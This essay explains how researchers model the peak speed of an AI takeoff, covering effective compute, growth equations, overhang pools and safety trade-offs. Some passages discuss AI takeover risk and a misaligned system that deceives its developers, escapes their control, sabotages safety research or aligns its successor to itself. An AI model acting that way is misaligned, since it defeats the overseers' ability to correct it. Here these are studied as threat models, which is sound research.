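# The maximum speed of an AI takeoff and how to model it

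## What the maximum speed of a takeoff means

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves much faster than before because AI systems can do most cognitive work, including improving AI. Nobody has observed one, so the economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers who study takeoffs rely on simple mathematical models, many adapted from the theory of economic growth.

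Much of that work is about takeoff duration, the time from the beginning of a takeoff to some chosen end point. The maximum takeoff speed, or peak rate, is the highest rate at which capability rises during the takeoff, either at an instant or averaged over a stated window such as a month. Two takeoffs of the same duration can have very different peak rates, just as two hour-long car journeys can have very different top speeds.

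### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

A model of takeoff speed needs a quantity that rises, but capability has no natural unit, so models usually use effective compute instead. The physical compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better software lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) therefore defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, defines the term in the same way.

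Researchers measure growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the changes are huge and because multiplying quantities means adding their OOMs. If software becomes ten times as efficient and physical compute grows a hundredfold, effective compute grows a thousandfold, or 1 + 2 = 3 OOMs. Takeoff speed is measured in OOMs of effective compute per year.

Effective compute measures what goes into a system, and its definition doesn't specify how much more a system can do with ten times as much. A peak in OOMs a year is therefore a peak in the growth rate of capability only to the extent that effective compute tracks capability.

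### Duration and peak on one path

Take an invented takeoff that begins at month 0 and is over at month 30.

| Months since the start | OOMs gained in the half-year | Total OOMs since the start | Speed (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6–12 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 12–18 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 18–24 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 24–30 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

The takeoff lasts two and a half years. Effective compute grows by 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a millionfold, at an average of 2.4 OOMs a year. Measured over half-year periods, growth peaks at a rate of 6 OOMs a year between months 12 and 18.

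Over a full year, the peak is only 4 OOMs per year, because any twelve months that contain the fast half-year also contain six slower months. If progress within the fast half-year was uneven, the speed at some instant was higher than 6 OOMs per year. A peak rate therefore means little without the length of time it is averaged over.

A takeoff at a steady 2.4 OOMs a year would make the same total progress in the same time, but its maximum speed, measured over half-year periods, would be less than half as high.

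### The recent pace as a yardstick

Whether 6 OOMs a year is fast depends on how quickly AI was improving beforehand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. On the best-known estimate for software, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, which is slightly more than one OOM. A reasonable round figure for the recent pace of all progress is about tenfold a year, with software alone contributing roughly half an OOM. At that pace, the progress in the table's fast half-year would take three years.

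The software factor is the less certain of the two. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an Epoch AI estimate of ten times a year for the whole process. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Developers may find it easier to reproduce an old result with less compute than to produce a new one, so the figure may not apply to progress at the frontier. Still, if software improves tenfold a year, the recent pace of all progress is 40 to 50 times a year, and a takeoff of a given speed in OOMs is a smaller departure from normal than the threefold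 estimate suggests.

Benchmarks offer a partial check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. According to Epoch AI, its frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points per OOM. At that rate, 14 points a year would correspond to about 0.9 OOMs of effective compute a year, close to the round figure.

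The agreement is encouraging but loose. The slope comes from a rough regression across models, and the conversion treats gains in software and compute as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this assumption: software progress has been faster at the largest scales of training than at small ones. The Epoch trend uses data only up to September 2026, so it leaves out newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which appear in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November.

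METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses another measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold a year, for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Neither number is a growth rate of effective compute, and the resemblance to tenfold is probably a coincidence of units. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the strongest model METR had charted by then was already at that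 level.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Authors place the start and the end of takeoff in quite different places, and the peak moves with them.

Some models treat takeoff as the period in which overhangs are used up. Overhangs are improvements in spending, hardware efficiency or software efficiency that are already possible but not yet made. In these models, takeoff begins when AI can do roughly 90% or more of cognitive work and ends when no overhang remains. Human labour and money hold progress back until AI reaches that threshold, and then the overhangs shrink quickly.

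Davidson's takeoff starts much earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It ends with AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computers to run enough copies of the AI to replace the human workers. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5%, while AI might already be transforming the economy by the time it reached 50%. He also considers defining takeoff by output, as the time between economic growth of 5% a year and growth of 30% a year, but capabilities could rise explosively while bottlenecks delayed their effect on the economy.

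Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, base the threshold on research at AI companies. They start with AI that can replace each human researcher there with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives about 900 times as much thinking. Humans could still be doing most other work in the economy at that point.

Cunningham and colleagues study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They use no automation threshold. The acceleration could begin while people still did part of the research, or fail to begin even after AI had taken over all of it, if each further improvement was much harder to find than the last.

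If AI in the table's example could automate 20% of cognitive tasks at month 0, 90% shortly before month 12, and all of them at month 12, then a takeoff by Davidson's definition lasts one year and has a maximum speed of 2 OOMs a year. A takeoff defined as starting at 90% lasts about a year and a half and has a maximum speed of 6 OOMs a year. The events are the same under both definitions, but the maximum speed differs by a factor of three because Davidson's takeoff ends just before the fastest period.

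This worry is realistic. Davidson's best guess is that AI would go from matching human professionals at practically all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing them in less than a year, because automated researchers would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold. That period comes after his window ends. He chose the earlier window because he thought people disagreed more about how AI would reach human level. He computes a duration, roughly the distance in effective compute divided by the average speed. To find the peak speed, it is safer to extend the window until growth has clearly slowed.

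The choice of what to measure has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate sharply while broad capabilities and economic output did not. The growth of effective compute would then peak without a matching peak in the other two. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the training process it is good at and then stalls on the others. Such a takeoff could have several local peaks in speed, and its maximum speed would be the highest of them.

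### From Good's explosion to Christiano's doublings

The idea is older than any of these definitions. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't say how fast it would be. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if improvements become harder to find or if some other input to research runs short.

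Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, extended Good's argument in the 2000s and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for it. The term has since become less precise. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the 2026 paper, found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI that improves itself with full autonomy. They therefore stopped using it as a technical term, and their paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead.

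In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the argument as a rough equation, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. His takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, a period that Davidson's window leaves out. Under this equation, speed peaks when effort is largest relative to the difficulty of the next improvement. This may not be when effort is greatest, because difficulty may have risen even more by then.

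In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano shifted the discussion to economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This test concerns growth before the one-year doubling, so it indicates little about the maximum speed, and a slow takeoff can still become extremely fast later.

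*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, sorts the main positions in these terms. According to the essay, Yudkowsky expects growth to shoot upwards with no significant doublings along the way. Christiano expects a similar curve, but with complete doublings that each take about a year. The economist Robin Hanson expects a switch to a new steady rate, at which the economy doubles every few weeks or months. In Hanson's scenario, that steady rate is the maximum speed. A doubling every month is about 3.6 OOMs of output a year for as long as it lasts. The curves the essay ascribes to Yudkowsky and Christiano are roughly hyperbolic, and the essay adds that such growth would presumably level off near some fundamental limit. Calculating the maximum speed on these curves requires an assumption about that limit.

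### Why unlimited growth has no maximum speed

Let S be the level of AI capability, and start from Bostrom's ratio. If AI systems do the research, it is natural to suppose that optimisation power rises in proportion to S. Suppose also that each advance makes the next a little easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/S^e for some number e above zero. Dividing one by the other, and choosing units that make the constant equal to one, gives

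dS/dt = S^(1+e).

The exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. With e = 0.5, the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to the level of capability, S, is 1.5, so a 1% increase in S raises improvement per year by about 1.5%. The proportional growth rate therefore rises, because improvement per year has increased by a larger percentage than S.

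Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes. An elasticity of exactly 1 keeps the proportional growth rate constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, the rate falls toward zero. An elasticity above 1, with outside inputs held fixed, is their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

To see where the accelerating case leads, gather the terms in S on one side, S^−(1+e) dS = dt, and integrate from S = 1 at time zero. The result is

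S = (1 − et)^(−1/e).

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/e, where S becomes infinite. For e = 0.5 this happens at t = 2. If time is in years, S reaches 4 after 1 year, 16 after 1.5 years, 100 after 1.8 years and 10,000 after 1.98 years.

The first doubling takes about seven months, and each one after that takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly two years in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

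The speed behaves in the same way. It starts at 0.43 OOMs a year, passes 4.3 at 1.8 years and 43 at 1.98 years, and grows without limit as t approaches two years, so it has no maximum. A smaller e only delays this. With e = 0.01, the speed becomes infinite at t = 100.

If the elasticity is 1 or less, the speed has a maximum, but an uninformative one, because the speed is either constant or highest at the start. If the elasticity starts above 1 and falls towards it, growth can accelerate and then settle at a finite rate, but whatever lowers the elasticity is already limiting growth.

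Real capabilities cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop being true before t = 2, and the peak speed depends on when and how that happens. The model therefore needs something to stop the growth. The main candidates are a limited stock of unused improvements, research returns that fall as software nears its limits, a shortage of compute and training time, and how fast the wider economy can supply what AI development needs.

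A crude version shows how much the maximum speed depends on this choice. It multiplies the right-hand side by (1 − S/M), where M is a ceiling on capability, and keeps e = 0.5. Growth accelerates at first, is fastest when S reaches a third of the ceiling, and slows towards zero as S approaches M. The maximum speed is about 17 OOMs a year with a ceiling of 10,000 times the starting level, and about 167 with a ceiling of a million times.

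S takes almost the same time to get from the start to 99% of the ceiling in both cases, 2.04 years in the first and 2.00 years in the second, because nearly all of that time passes while S is still small and far below the ceiling. Averaged over the fastest month, the two peak speeds are about 14 and 38 OOMs a year, so even the size of the difference between them depends on the averaging window.

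## Why the peak rate could matter more than the length of takeoff

Catastrophe, above all a permanent loss of human control over AI, seems most likely around the takeoff, because that is when AI systems change fastest and first become able to resist correction. Developers hope to keep control by handing AI systems more and more of the work of alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. People would align one generation of systems, that generation would help align a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to systems that no human could check alone.

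*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an essay from the GPT-4 era that reconstructs the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy. It favors gradual progress over jumps, even if the takeoff as a whole is fast, because gradual progress gives developers a better chance of using each model to align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that any such plan requires developers to have enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity.

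If each AI system helps check its successor, the process fails where the capability gap between the two is widest. When capability rises steadily, each system checks a successor only a little stronger than itself. But if most of the rise comes in one burst, a system from before the burst has to check one far more capable, and slower progress before and after the burst doesn't narrow that gap.

There is little evidence that danger concentrates in the takeoff. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, works through an example in which AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model on those figures in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months.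 But the forecasters offer their numbers only as an example, and Gan chose the shape of the danger curve, so the concentration is an assumption. Gan also cites lower estimates, including surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. A lower total risk would make takeoff less frightening, but it wouldn't settle whether the danger depends on the peak rate.

### The largest gain in a window

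The idea of a widest gap can be made exact. Let L be the time people and their AI helpers need to understand a new system well enough to find and correct its faults. While they work, the frontier moves on. The exposure is the largest distance that ever opens up between the newest system and the newest one they understand. If C(t) is the number of OOMs gained by month t, then

exposure = the largest value of C(t + L) − C(t), over all t.

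Dividing the exposure by L gives the peak rate averaged over a window of length L. The measure is an illustration rather than a published result, and so are these three paths, each of which gains 6 OOMs:

- Path A takes 12 months at an even 0.5 OOMs a month, about six times the recent pace.
- Path B also takes 12 months but gains 4 OOMs in a single month. The other 2 OOMs are spread evenly over the remaining eleven months.
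- Path C takes 6 months at an even 1 OOM a month.

| Time needed to understand a system (L) | Exposure on A (OOMs) | Exposure on B (OOMs) | Exposure on C (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If understanding a system takes a month, B is by far the most dangerous path, even though C takes half as long. Someone who compared only durations would rate A and B as equally dangerous and C as the most dangerous.

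But the ranking depends on L. C overtakes B once L passes about 4.7 months. At 12 months all three paths are equal, because nobody understands the first system of the takeoff until the last one exists.

B runs at 48 OOMs a year during its fast month, but one day at that rate would add only about 0.13 OOMs, less than A gains in an ordinary month. For safety, the peak rate should be measured over the time it takes to catch up with a new system.

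The time L probably differs from one kind of safety work to another. Testing a model for known faults might take weeks, while finding out how it behaves after months of use takes months. A takeoff can therefore be slow enough for some kinds of safety work and far too fast for others.

Taking the largest gap also involves an assumption about risk, because the peak matters only if doubling the gap more than doubles the risk. If risk is proportional to the gap and accumulates over time, the total is 6 × L on all three paths, since every OOM stays poorly understood for exactly L, whenever it arrives. If risk grows with the square of the gap, for instance, adding up the squares of the monthly gains gives 3 for A, 6 for C and about 16 for B.

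There is fair reason to expect something like the second case, because a helper that can catch most of a slightly stronger system's mistakes may be completely fooled by a much stronger one. Risk could therefore stay low until the gap between them passes some point, then climb steeply. Nobody knows where that point lies for the systems involved in a takeoff.

### Total time

Many people who worry about fast takeoffs worry that they would be too short. Governments need months or years to draft, approve and apply a rule, and they usually start only once a problem is visible. People also need time to learn what AI can do and to guard against it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* makes both points. On this view, A and B are equally good because both last 12 months, and C is the worst.

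Much of this disagreement is about L, because duration matters more when the response is slower. If a new law takes a year, L is 12 months and the exposure is 6 OOMs on every path. Smoothing out B's burst would not help legislators, but stretching the takeoff to an even 24 months would halve their exposure to 3 OOMs. A laboratory that can test a new system in a month would benefit greatly from smoothing out the burst, but almost not at all from stretching B's quiet months.

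Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal reason to care about the rate itself. In their model, a company decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful, and it cannot reverse any scaling up. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects appear only over time. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology is good or lose less if it is harmful.

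Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap to match the path it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company that stays below the cap does so because bad news might still come, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society loses nothing from this caution.

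This supports limiting the speed, but it isn't quite an argument about the highest speed, because the cap can be loosened after reassuring evidence. A burst of 4 OOMs could be acceptable once people had learned enough, whereas 0.5 OOMs in a month could be too much when they knew very little.

### Time at the levels that matter most

The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in the takeoff than early, because going too quickly is riskier then and smarter AI systems make each month of safety work more productive. It calls the pace of progress an "imperfect proxy" for the risk it wants to reduce. It objects to holding research computing at a constant low share because most of the added time comes at relatively low capability levels, where it helps least.

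Suppose the last 2 of the 6 OOMs are the critical ones. Path A spends 4 months in that range and path C spends 2. Path B spends 11 months there if its burst comes in the first month, but only two weeks if the burst comes in the last month.

Both versions of B have the same duration and peak rate, yet one gives the most time at critical levels and the other the least. A maximum speed therefore needs to be stated with the capability level at which it occurs, as well as the window over which it is measured. In practice, the views may often agree. Capability in Gan's scenario rises slowly for a year and covers the upper half of its range in the last 3 months, so growth is fastest at the most dangerous levels. The views would disagree if growth slowed well before those levels.

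### What earlier safety work is worth later

Gan's model contains a more direct challenge to the peak. It divides the danger into two parts, following a distinction of Bostrom's. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates for every month the system is there. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the frontier moves and not on how fast. Writing F for capability, h for state hazard per month and k for step hazard per unit of capability, the hazard rate is

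hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge.

If S stays at zero, speed adds no danger. The step hazard has the same total on every path that covers the same levels, and the state hazard is lower on a faster path because less time passes at each level. If h is the same at every level, C has half the state hazard of A or B and is the safest of the three.

Slowing down helps in this model only because safety research adds to S in the meantime. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a trade-off in which slower research gives knowledge more months to grow before each level but also lets state hazard accumulate for longer.

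Gan picks a growth rate for knowledge that reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. At that rate, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. We can apply the same rate to the three paths if we assume that every OOM carries the same step hazard, that safety research begins with the takeoff, and that state hazard is small enough to ignore.

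| Path | Share of the step hazard that remains after safety research |
|---|---|
| A | 62% |
| B, burst in the first month | 84% |
| B, burst in the last month | 46% |
| C | 78% |

B with a late burst is now the safest path, though it does badly on both the window measure and the critical-levels view, because eleven months of research come before most of the climb. It remains the safest even if the hazard per OOM rises ninefold over the takeoff.

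Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that protects every later model, and says the results depend on how well it carries over. If lessons from today's systems hold for systems 4 OOMs beyond them, people can prepare for a burst in advance and its speed matters little. If each generation fails in new ways that nobody can study until it exists, most of that preparation is wasted and the gap in understanding matters most. Existing safety research cannot settle this because no one has had systems from a takeoff to test it on.

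Preparing for the burst also requires some idea of when it will come. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which improvements arrive at random and more often as capability grows. Even for an observer who knows every parameter, uncertainty about when growth will become infinite shrinks only in proportion to the time left. In such a world, people would need to do safety work early and continuously, because they could not time it for the last months before the burst.

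### The level reached

The simplest rival view is that speed doesn't matter. A system able to deceive its developers and escape their control is dangerous however gradually it arrived. If alignment methods fail at that level, a slow approach only delays the failure, and if they work, a fast approach does no harm. All three paths end at 6 OOMs, so on this view they are equally dangerous, and only a path that stops earlier would be safer.

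This argument is right about the worst case, in which a project fails on any schedule because it needs knowledge it can't obtain. It is less convincing when the knowledge can be obtained but takes time, because the methods available at 6 OOMs then depend on the path taken to get there.

Another weakness of the peak measure is that people could lose control before the fastest part of the takeoff. On B with a late burst, capability passes 1.5 OOMs after about eight months. If that level were enough for AI systems to take control, or to make later correction impossible, the speed in the twelfth month would not affect the outcome. The window measure should therefore cover only the part of the takeoff in which people can still affect what happens.

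### Choosing to go slower

Technical models estimate how fast progress could go, but whether it goes that fast depends partly on people's decisions. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that three founders of OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, once suggested a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. If such a limit held at 0.5 OOMs a month, path C would become path A. Path B's burst would take eight months instead of one, and the whole path would take 19 months. With L at one month, the exposure would be 0.5 OOMs in every case, and the technical peak would have little practical importance.

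A reader of that essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks restraint is possible but hard, especially between countries, and he doubts that the incentives to race are as bad as people assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. A country that expects its rival to hold back has a strong reason to hold back too, as long as both believe the numbers.

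Technical speed would be decisive if nobody could slow down, but it would matter even if developers could, because a higher technical peak makes restraint harder to sustain. If the technology allows C, a developer that breaks the limit for one month gets 0.5 OOMs ahead of those that comply. If it allows B, breaking the limit in the fast month puts the developer 3.5 OOMs ahead, perhaps before anybody notices. A high peak therefore makes cheating more rewarding and leaves inspectors less time to catch it.

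### A peak too high to be worth lowering

Someone could accept the whole argument for the peak and still think it has no practical use. Suppose the chain of helpers can tolerate a gap of only 0.01 OOMs. If L is one month, A's gap is 50 times that limit and B's is 400 times. Halving B's burst would take enormous effort and would not change the outcome.

That follows if the tolerable gap is known to be tiny. If it's very uncertain, partly reducing the largest gap still helps. Suppose the tolerable gap is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 0.01 and 100 OOMs. Cutting the largest gap from 4 OOMs to 2 then has about an 8% chance of avoiding a failure, and cutting it to 0.5 has about a 23% chance. The range is arbitrary, but with any spread-out range, no single reduction is decisive, and halving the gap is worthwhile if it takes little effort.

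### Whether safety work would speed up too

So far this section has assumed that L stays fixed while capability grows rapidly. That's a strong assumption, because the systems that accelerate AI research could also accelerate safety research. Carlsmith argues in another essay that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. If they succeed, L shrinks as capability rises.

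How much this helps depends on how evenly the two kinds of research speed up. Suppose that when capability progress becomes x times as fast, safety work becomes x^θ times as fast, where θ (theta) is between 0 and 1. L then shrinks by a factor of x^θ, so the gap, which is speed multiplied by L, grows by a factor of x^(1−θ). If θ = 0, safety work does not speed up, and B's exposure is eight times A's when L starts at a month. If θ = 0.5, the ratio falls to 2.8. If θ = 1, both kinds of research speed up equally and the ratio is 1, so the peak rate makes no difference.

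Li and colleagues reach a related conclusion about a race between capability and oversight in which each gets a fixed share of the effort. Except in one borderline case, whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on how strongly each kind of research responds to effort and how quickly its problems get harder, not on how the effort is divided. A larger share improves oversight's position at any given time, but oversight still eventually falls behind if its exponents for these two factors are worse than capability's.

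Nobody has measured θ, and published models differ even on its sign. In Gan's main scenario, capability research becomes 28 times as fast by the end of the takeoff, while safety research at its usual share of computing power doesn't speed up. Giving safety research all the computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes safety learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. Koh and Sanguanmoo go further in an extension of their model, where harms never become easier to mitigate as the technology scales up and can become harder.

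On the other side, Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that current AI models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The essay on OpenAI's strategy adds that checking alignment research should be much easier than doing it, so people could use AI help before they fully trust the AI. One reader doubted that this would stay true once the AI was smarter than whoever was checking its work.

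The parts of safety work that consist of thinking, coding and reading results could speed up enormously, but other parts would remain slow. A test of how a system behaves over weeks of use takes weeks. Large experiments have to wait for computers that are also needed for capability research. Human review runs at human speed, and skipping it means trusting the AI that did the work. That trust is hardest to justify for the most important work, because a misaligned system with access to AI research could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. The AI Futures Project stresses this danger.

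Steps like these set a minimum for L. Safety work might keep pace with capability for a while, but once L reaches its minimum, any further increase in the speed of capability progress widens the gap proportionally. With a minimum of one week, B's fast month would open a gap of nearly 1 OOM even if everything else in safety research had become instantaneous, compared with about 0.12 OOMs on A.

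## The view that unused room for improvement sets the peak

Overhangs are improvements that are already possible but not yet made. If takeoff is the period in which AI uses them up, its peak speed depends on how large the overhangs are at the start and how fast AI can work through them.

Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) turns this idea into a small model that outputs a maximum speed rather than a duration. Riché wrote it during a debate about pausing AI development. He had thought investing more money early might soften the takeoff, but the model gave the opposite result.

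### Three pools of improvement

Riché splits effective compute into three factors: the money spent on a training run, the number of operations each dollar buys (hardware efficiency), and the capability each operation yields (software efficiency). The factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency).

Riché treats each factor's overhang as a pool holding a fixed number of orders of magnitude (OOMs). Every improvement draws on one of the pools, and takeoff ends when all three are empty. Less commonly, people have used "overhang" for the fact that a trained model takes little compute to run, according to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Riché handles that fact separately, as the training/inference asymmetry.

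Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, roughly where AI can do more than 90% of cognitive work. Riché puts this level at 36, meaning the equivalent of 10^36 FLOP, and writes the condition as

36 = the sum, over the three pools, of initial size × share used.

The equation has no separate term for AI progress made before takeoff, so the easiest reading is that the 36 includes it. A lower threshold would raise the peak. If 10^30 FLOP were enough, the pools would still hold six more OOMs when takeoff began.

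Because the threshold is fixed, the total left in the pools when takeoff begins is also fixed, and only its split among the pools can vary. For example, if three hypothetical pools start with 4, 6 and 14 OOMs, and takeoff begins once 12 of the 24 OOMs are used up, then 12 OOMs remain however they are split.

| Pool | Initial size (OOMs) | Left at takeoff if all pools shrink evenly | Left at takeoff if investment rises early |
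|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hardware efficiency | 6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Software efficiency | 14 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Early spending brings takeoff forward, which leaves less time for progress in hardware and software. Companies cannot shrink all three overhangs at once, because faster progress everywhere only makes takeoff start sooner, at the same level. The mix of overhangs affects the peak because some are used up faster than others. In Riché's model, the software overhang is both the largest and the fastest to be used up.

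### From pools to a speed

The speed at the start of takeoff is

speed = the sum, over the three pools, of initial size × share left × consumption rate.

The consumption rate is the fraction of what is left that AI developers use up per unit of time. Before takeoff, Riché gives all three pools the same constant rate, C0. After the threshold, the rate for investment and hardware becomes C1 divided by a delay. His reasoning is that money and skilled work no longer hold progress back, so the only obstacles left are the time it takes to build, produce and upgrade things. For software there are two more factors:

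software consumption rate = (C1 / delay) × C2 × investment^(1/4).

The model has nine parameters: a size and a delay for each pool, and the constants C0, C1 and C2. These are the values for the constants and the investment pool:

| Parameter | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the investment pool | 4 OOMs | Riché's reading of Davidson's report |
| Delay for investment | 10 | Riché lists 15 months to build a new supercomputer but uses 10 |
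| C0 | 0.0037 per tenth of a year | Makes takeoff start close to 2040, as in Davidson's best guess |
| C1 | 0.37 per tenth of a year | Set at 100 × C0, which Riché calls arbitrary |
| C2 | 1/33 | Roughly cancels the investment factor in Davidson's best-guess scenario |

The other four parameters are the sizes and delays of the hardware and software pools. Only the ratios between the delays are supposed to matter.

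Taken at face value, these numbers mean that companies use up 3.7% of the remaining investment overhang each year before takeoff. Afterwards the rate is 37% a year, because the formula divides C1 by the delay of 10, so the jump for investment is tenfold instead of hundredfold. Even if all 4 OOMs were still unused at the threshold, investment would add only about 1.5 OOMs a year to the peak.

### How many AI researchers one computer can run

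The fourth root in the software term comes from the training/inference asymmetry, the number of copies of a new model that can run on the computers that trained it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs could therefore run 1,000 instances that need 30 GPUs each. A company that finishes training the first AI able to do research can put many copies of it to work as researchers the same day.

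To see how this staff grows with investment, suppose a company spends 100 times as much on a training run of the same length. At a fixed price per operation, its computer is 100 times as large. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size and its training data, suggest dividing the extra compute evenly between the two. The company therefore trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy of the larger model needs ten times as much compute to run, so the computer can run 100/10 = 10 times as many copies. The number of copies thus grows with the square root of investment.

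Ten times as many copies won't do ten times as much useful research, because they are all clones of one researcher. Riché assumes that 100 times as many clones produce ten times as much, which is another square root. Ten times as many then produce about 3.2 times as much, and the two square roots together make a fourth root:

research output ∝ (investment^(1/2))^(1/2) = investment^(1/4).

He leaves this factor out of the hardware and investment terms, where he expects other bottlenecks to cancel most of the benefit of extra researchers.

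The derivation depends on the size of the computer, but Riché's formula counts only investment. If chips became 100 times cheaper per operation, the same budget would buy a computer 100 times as large, and the company could again run ten times as many copies. A more consistent formula would use physical compute, so a fast improvement in chips before takeoff would raise the number of AI researchers just as a spending boom does.

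The second square root is a guess. Riché calls the losses small, arguing that a takeoff begins with many promising research directions to divide among the copies. But a square root can also mean heavy losses. Under it, 10,000 copies get only ten times as much done as 100. Without losses, 1,000 copies could do that much, so about nine in ten of the added copies are wasted.

### Two pairs of runs

Riché asks what happens to the peak if companies use up the investment overhang three times faster before takeoff. He runs the comparison without the training/inference asymmetry and then with it.

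| | Peak in the baseline (OOMs a year) | Peak with investment three times faster (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the asymmetry | 25.5 | 28 |
| With the asymmetry | 24 | 52 |

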